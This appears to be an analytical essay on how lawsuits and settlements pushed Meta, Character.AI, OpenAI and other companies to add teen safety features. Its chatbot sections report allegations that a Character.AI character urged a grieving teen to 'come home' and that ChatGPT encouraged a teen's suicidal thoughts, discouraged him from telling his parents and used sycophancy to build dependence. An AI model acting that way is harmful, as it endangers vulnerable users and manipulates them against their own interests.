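The payment is small relative to Meta's revenue. Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is $1.7 billion a year, or about 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. That share will fall if Meta keeps growing.

A safeguard that reduced Meta's revenue by 1% would cost about $2 billion a year at the 2025 rate, more than the settlement. If damages were all that mattered, Meta could have concluded that delaying such a safeguard had been worth it. Most protections for teenagers alone should cost much less, since teenagers are a minority of users, and the settlement makes delaying those protections look like a mistake. The agreement with the states also doesn't resolve the lawsuits against Meta by individuals and school districts.

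The timing gives some support to the idea that lawsuits led Meta to change its products before any jury reached a verdict. Families began suing over addictive design in 2022, school districts followed in January 2023, and states sued that October. Meta introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, 11 months after the states sued and 10 months after Gonzalez Rogers allowed many of the design claims to proceed. But Congress was considering child safety bills at the time, and Britain and the EU already had laws in force, so the lawsuits were only part of the reason. Instagram had also introduced a partial version of private accounts in 2021, before the lawsuits began.

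If George Volichenko's manager was right that Instagram's well-being team existed partly to protect against lawsuits, the threat of liability was affecting the company's staffing by 2022 or 2023. But the team's break reminder was still optional then, and hardly anyone turned it on.

The settlement goes further because it changes defaults, though many of its changes are old ideas. Instagram's staff had planned to launch hidden like counts in March 2020, so if Meta uses its full six months, teenagers will get them by default nearly seven years late. Meta must also adopt a default time limit and a night block, even though Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims over the lack of such features. A company that fears a huge verdict on one claim may agree to changes that the plaintiffs could not have won on another.

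Other companies have changed less in response to lawsuits, as far as outsiders can tell:

- **Snap** removed its speed filter after *Lemmon*. Its more recent change, to stop suggesting children as contacts to adults they don't know, came after demands from Ofcom in Britain.
- **YouTube** turned autoplay off by default for teenagers in 2021, before the main design suits and around the time Britain's Design Code took full effect. On this point it did more five years ago than Meta's settlement requires now.
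- **TikTok** set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers in March 2023, when it faced both lawsuits and calls for a ban. Teenagers could enter a passcode and carry on. NPR reported in 2024, from documents in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company, that the limit had reduced average use in a test from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

TikTok's experience is a reason to be cautious about time limits. Meta's limit should be harder to evade because a parent must give permission to lift it, but tired parents may give permission once and never think about it again.

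None of the three companies appears to have joined Meta's deal. Neither Google nor TikTok replied when reporters asked about it on the day of the announcement. All three have settled individual lawsuits, which compensates the plaintiffs but doesn't necessarily change the product for anyone else.

Settlements can also keep evidence from the public. Trials have revealed much of what outsiders know about Meta's private accounts, break reminders and pay, and Rossini points out that the Oakland settlement ended the process that was bringing more evidence into the open. Companies have the strongest incentive to settle when their documents are most embarrassing, so the public may never see the most informative evidence.

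### What the settlement leaves out

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called the deal real progress but told Gioino he had hoped it would be as strong as what his state had obtained in court. He wanted a direct ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages.

His second point shows a weakness in the daily limit. Most unwanted sexual advances in Instagram's own survey came through direct messages, which the time limit and night block exempt so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family. The exemption is reasonable for a limit meant to reduce scrolling, but it means that other terms have to protect teenagers from predators. In those terms, Meta mostly promises to maintain its existing practices, such as private accounts, and to make it harder for suspicious adults to find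 teenagers.

Béjar, who had testified in Oakland the week before, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement "addresses but does not solve very significant problems" and that parents should not take it as an all-clear. Fairplay objects that Meta may keep its recommendation software on by default, and Jennifer King of Stanford University notes that the settlement does not cover infinite scroll.

Meta says it has worked for years to protect teenagers and that the agreement sets a new standard for the industry. It also says app stores should have to verify users' ages for every app. A shared age check would spare families from repeating the process for each company. It would also move some of the cost and blame from Meta to Apple and Google.

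Both sides have a point. The states could have held out for stronger terms, but they would have risked losing at trial or on appeal, and teenagers would have waited years for any result. As the privacy lawyer Phillip Yannella told Gioino, the changes are steps in the right direction "that weren't there yesterday".

### When liability makes companies remove too much

Some critics think the settlement requires too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects most to the age checks, which it argues threaten the privacy and anonymity of all users, including adults (EFF, 2026). The agreement limits how many minors Meta may mistake for adults, but not how many adults it may mistake for minors. Those adults can appeal, though Meta has much less to lose by getting their cases wrong.

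EFF also objects that teenagers must give up privacy to get more freedom. To have a restriction loosened, a teenager has to link accounts with a parent, who can then see the usernames of the teenager's contacts and of people who message the teenager. This may be acceptable for most families, but a gay teenager with hostile parents could have good reason to refuse.

EFF also fears that the settlement will limit what teenagers can read. Meta already keeps some subjects from them, and the settlement lets states enforce those restrictions. Meta has used its restricted-goods rule to remove information about abortion medication, and it has applied its nudity rule inconsistently to posts about breast cancer. If a state can take Meta to court for showing teenagers too much, but nobody can do so for showing them too little, Meta's safest course is to remove anything doubtful.

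An earlier change to Section 230 suggests this could happen. In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. It let victims sue websites that knowingly helped traffickers and made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution.

Within days of the Senate's vote, before the president had signed the law, Craigslist closed its American personal ads, which most people used to look for a date. "Any tool or service can be misused," the company wrote, adding that it could not put its other services at risk. The ads were free, so Craigslist gave up little revenue. Many users lost a service they valued, but that loss did not appear in the company's accounts.

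Prosecutors hardly used the law. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that the Justice Department had brought one case under the new criminal provision. It also found that the market for sex advertisements had broken up and partly moved abroad, where American police had more trouble getting information. Sex workers complained that they had lost websites they used to screen out dangerous clients.

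FOSTA shows that fear of liability can change a company's behaviour very quickly, even with very few lawsuits. It also shows that companies will delete too much when deletion is the easiest way to avoid liability. Design claims carry less of this risk when they concern features such as visible like counts or speed filters, because a company can remove these without silencing anyone. The risk is greater when a settlement covers subjects such as sex, drugs and eating disorders, because a rule that hides dangerous posts can also hide helpful ones.

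## Lawsuits over chatbots and what companies changed

When families sued Meta and Snap, their lawyers had to get around Section 230 because other users had written the posts. A chatbot company has more trouble using that defence because its own model generated the words. The best-known case began in October 2024, and chatbot companies have added many safeguards since then. But judges have decided very little about who is liable, and the company in that case has since gone bankrupt.

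### Who wrote the words

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a passenger about bereavement fares, and ordered it to pay about C$800. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Section 230 may still help chatbot companies in some cases, because users' prompts influence the answers and, on some apps, users also design the characters. OpenAI has raised Section 230 in one of its cases, but courts have not settled how far it applies.

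Families who sue over a chatbot also tend to have better evidence than families who sue over social media, because a chatbot's log contains every message. A teenager scrolls past thousands of posts, and afterwards nobody may know which ones mattered. But the log can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot, so a company can still argue that the user was already ill, as Meta did in Los Angeles.

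### From launch to the first lawsuit

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a chatbot called LaMDA at Google and asked to release it to the public in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees had worried that people would read too much meaning into a machine's words. This account comes from a complaint summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, and no court has tested it at trial.

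The two engineers left Google that November and founded Character Technologies. Their app, Character.AI, opened to the public in September 2022. Users could talk with imitations of celebrities and fictional heroes, or with characters that claimed to be therapists.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months and felt he had fallen in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He quit his basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after the character urged him to "come home".

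Setzer's parents and therapist could see that something was wrong, but the evidence was in his conversations on the company's app. Three months before his death, Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, had also died by suicide after telling a Character.AI chatbot about her suicidal thoughts.

In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license Character Technologies' technology and bring both of its founders back to Google. The company's app lost its 12-plus rating around the same time. In October, Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google.

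### What the judge decided in May 2025

Judge Anne Conway allowed almost all of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage she had to assume that the complaint's allegations were true and decide only whether they would be enough for a case.

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She reasoned that speech communicates ideas, and that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model did so.

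The company also argued that its app was a service, so the law on defective products didn't apply. Courts usually refuse to treat ideas and words as products. Conway therefore allowed product claims over the app's design but not over what the characters said. Garcia had complained, for example, that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and had no way to report problems or exclude indecent content.

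Conway also ruled that Garcia had alleged enough to establish a duty of care, because the company had released a product with foreseeable risks that it could control. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress. She did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Setzer's death, and she left the question of speech for later.

The law professor Eric Goldman strongly disagrees with the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are speech by definition, and that an app's defects can't be separated from its content because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. He has a point about human mannerisms, since a character that says "uhm" is using a word, but his argument seems much weaker for a missing button to report a problem. He also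 wrote that the government could not constitutionally require age checks online, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free speech group FIRE, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. There was no trial, so the ruling remains one judge's preliminary view. The ruling still mattered to other companies because it showed that a chatbot lawsuit could survive long enough to become expensive.

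### How soon Character.AI's safeguards followed

| Safeguard | Date | Legal step before it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide-prevention pop-up and stricter filters for minors | October 2024 | Garcia's suit | Same day |
| Separate model for teenagers | December 2024 | Suit by two Texas families | Days |
| End of open-ended chat for under-18s | Announced 29 October 2025, in force 25 November | Garcia ruling, 21 May 2025 | 161 days to the announcement |

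The first two gaps are so short that the work must have begun before the suits. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the October 2024 changes came on the day Garcia sued, and new filters take more than a day to design, test and release. Anderson (2024), in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, reports that the company had been investing in its safety team for six months. The company may have known that a suit was coming or timed its announcement to soften the news. Either way, the changes came about eight months after Setzer's death.

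The company had already promised the model for teenagers in November 2024, before the Texas families sued. Futurism had published stories about characters that invited users to discuss suicidal thoughts and others that engaged in child sexual abuse role play, so the press probably deserves more credit for this safeguard than the second suit does. Parental controls were still in development when the company released the model, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

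Character.AI made its largest change 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son's death. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* that the company stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its characters and introduced a system to check ages. The safeguard lag was about four years if measured from the concerns at Google in 2021. Those concerns arose at a different company, but the engineers who wanted to release LaMDA there later built Character.AI.

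In its announcement, which Movieguide quotes, the company gave news reports and questions from regulators as its reasons. It didn't mention the lawsuits, perhaps because it didn't want to seem to admit fault. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements. But a company may still worry about how an admission would look to the public.

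The change may also have saved the company money. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that fewer than 10% of the company's users said they were under 18. The company was spending about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If teenagers accounted for a tenth of each, they cost about $1 million a month to serve and brought in at most $530,000. This estimate is rough because teenagers may have used the app more than adults, and many probably lied about their age.

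Garcia told Bloomberg Government that age verification was meaningless unless Character.AI explained how it would work (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). If the software misclassified a 15-year-old as an adult, the teenager would keep full access to the characters.

### A company that cannot pay

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and says the company will shut the app down if nobody makes a suitable offer for it.

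Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's court declaration, reports that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026. That was about $7 million a month, more than its revenue in even its best month. It was also paying salaries and legal costs, and by August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

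Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court awards, which Shavell saw as a reason to prefer regulation. In the earlier example, a $10 million safeguard would prevent a 10% chance of a $500 million harm. Suppose the victims were certain to win the full amount:

| What the company could pay | Expected damages without the safeguard | Does the safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|
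| $500 million or more | $50 million | Yes |
| $100 million | $10 million | Breaks even |
| $20 million | $2 million | No |

The problem is worse if the company will probably fail anyway. If it had an even chance of running out of money before a trial, it would need $200 million at stake for the safeguard to pay for itself.

Victims also have to share what is left with the company's other creditors. Character Technologies had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. If that were all the money available, and injured families had won $500 million on top of $50 million in other debts, equally ranked creditors would each receive less than four cents per dollar owed.

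According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company has asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which would generally keep people with old claims from pursuing the buyer. Such requests are normal in bankruptcy and can help victims too, because buyers pay more for assets without lawsuits attached. But a buyer that kept the app running would get its users and technology without having to pay for past injuries. Dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 3 and 4 December.

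Character.AI took lawsuits seriously despite being short of money. It ended open-ended chat for minors, while OpenAI, a far richer company, continued to offer ChatGPT to teenagers. Companies must pay legal fees long before a verdict, and managers who hope to raise money or sell the company have reason to protect its reputation. Damages are a weaker deterrent when a company couldn't pay them in full, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. This matters most for start-ups whose founders expect the company either to make them very rich or to close.

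### Whether insurance would help

Insurance could provide money for victims and give a start-up a reason to be careful. Suppose the law required the company in the example to carry $500 million of cover. An insurer would want a premium of at least $50 million without the safeguard, but could charge almost nothing for this risk if the company had a safeguard that worked perfectly. The company would therefore save money by spending $10 million on the safeguard. A company that could afford neither the premium nor the safeguard could not launch.

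The requirement matters because a company with only $20 million to lose has little reason to buy $500 million of cover voluntarily. The insurer also needs to be able to tell a safe chatbot from a dangerous one. This is harder than assessing risk in car insurance, because car insurers have decades of accident records, while chatbot companies change their models every few months. If the insurer charged every company the same price, cover would compensate victims but make companies less careful.

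Liability policies also usually exclude harm that the insured company expected or intended. An insurer might refuse to pay if it found a memo warning of the danger, leaving victims without money in the cases where the company knew of the risk. The exclusion is reasonable, but it gives a company another reason not to study its product. The terms of the Character.AI settlements are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether an insurer paid any of the money.

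### Google, the founders and other investors

Victims of a company that cannot pay damages will look for a wealthier defendant. Conway let Garcia pursue Google on two grounds, both based on allegations that Google denied.

The first claim is that Google made a defective component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's model and substantially helped build it into the app. The second claim is that Google aided and abetted wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. On knowledge, Conway pointed to Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers, and on help, to cloud computing services that Google had adapted to the start-up's needs. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to helping it break the law.

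Goldman objects that the first theory could make any company that supplies a language model responsible for whatever its customers build. Suppliers might then stop letting outside developers use their models, which would strengthen the few big companies that own them. He adds that Google had not yet had a chance to show what had changed since 2021. Both objections are serious, but a supplier's liability could make up for a start-up's lack of money. A supplier that might have to pay $500 million would have good reason to require age checks before it signed a contract.

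Google settled, so no court decided whether it was liable. The founders' position also remained unresolved. They had argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that question. Ordinary shareholders face less risk, since they normally lose no more than they invested.

Garcia alleged that the 2024 deal with Google left behind "a shell of a company". The company could not use any part of the $2.7 billion that went to shareholders to compensate users. The deal came after Setzer's death and less than three months before Garcia, his mother, sued.

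### The claims against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, informed him about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused his death. It argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms and had thought about suicide long before he used it. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. If so, that is some evidence that its safeguards worked, but it also means that ChatGPT let conversations continue despite more than 100 signs of danger. The case is still open.

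Many similar suits have followed, and California courts are handling some of them together. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four complaints on 14 October 2026, in addition to a dozen they had already filed. The day before, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

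Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. They also accuse it of using sycophancy to build dependence and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

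The states behind the eight lawsuits share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints, so these aren't eight independent investigations. Still, the lawsuits may be a bigger threat to OpenAI than their number suggests, because OpenAI has to defend itself in eight courts that can reach different conclusions. A state that sues over misleading claims also doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. New Mexico won its verdict against Meta with a claim of this kind.

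The states' evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosures about the Hugging Face security incident, just as Meta's opponents used the company's internal research. Publishing failures may therefore make a company easier to sue, but hiding them risks a stronger claim of deception.

No court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death or injury. The allegations against OpenAI are untested, and Character.AI settled before a jury could consider those against it. So far, companies have responded to the cost of defending lawsuits and the fear of losing them.

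### What the dates can show

| Company | Lawsuit | Later safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia, October 2024 | End of open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | 13 months |
| OpenAI | Raine, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | About a month |
| OpenAI | Florida, June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | About two months |
| Meta | New Mexico, December 2023, mainly over social media | AI characters suspended for teenagers, January 2026 | About two years, shortly before trial |

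Dates can rule out some explanations. Conway's ruling can't have caused safeguards that Character.AI introduced in 2024. But a safeguard that follows a lawsuit may have had another cause, especially when a company is under constant pressure. If lawsuits, hearings, new laws and damaging news stories arrived at random, averaging one a month in total, a safeguard announced on a random day would have a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of coming within a month after one of them. At two a month, the chance would be 86%.

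Character.AI faced additional pressure in the seven weeks before it announced the end of open-ended chat for minors. The FTC began an inquiry into chatbot companies, more families sued, and Garcia testified to the Senate (Garcia, 2025). California's governor signed the state's chatbot law, and eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* suggests the law was one reason for the change. In the week of the announcement, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

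The change Character.AI made is better evidence of its motive than the timing. California's law required reminders and a protocol on suicide but let minors keep talking to chatbots, so it doesn't explain why the company went much further and ended those conversations. The Senate bill would have gone that far, but the company had presumably decided before that week. Ending the conversations removed the main source of future claims by children's families, which fits a fear of lawsuits, but also a fear of more bad publicity or of the bill becoming law.

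It is also hard to tell from dates alone why OpenAI introduced parental controls. The company released them a month after the Raine suit, but the suit was front-page news, so the effect of the legal pressure is hard to separate from that of the press coverage. A trial might have revealed more about Character.AI's reasons, but the parties settled.

### Companies that acted before anyone sued

OpenAI switched ChatGPT to a less sycophantic model about three weeks before the Raines sued, but users had been complaining since April. Replika restricted erotic role play in early 2023, around the time Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop using Italians' data. Anthropic has required users of its Claude chatbot to be at least 18 since it opened to the public in 2023. This was an early precaution, but it is weak to the extent that it depends on users telling the truth. Anthropic also probably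 lost less business by it than an app popular with teenagers would have.

If Garcia's account is right, Google's refusal to release LaMDA in 2021 is the clearest case of a company holding back a new product because of risks its own staff had identified, before any member of the public had used it. Garcia alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas founded their company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. Even if they had no such plan, Google's caution didn't keep this kind of chatbot away from children for long, because the two engineers left and released one through a start-up, which had much less to lose from a lawsuit.
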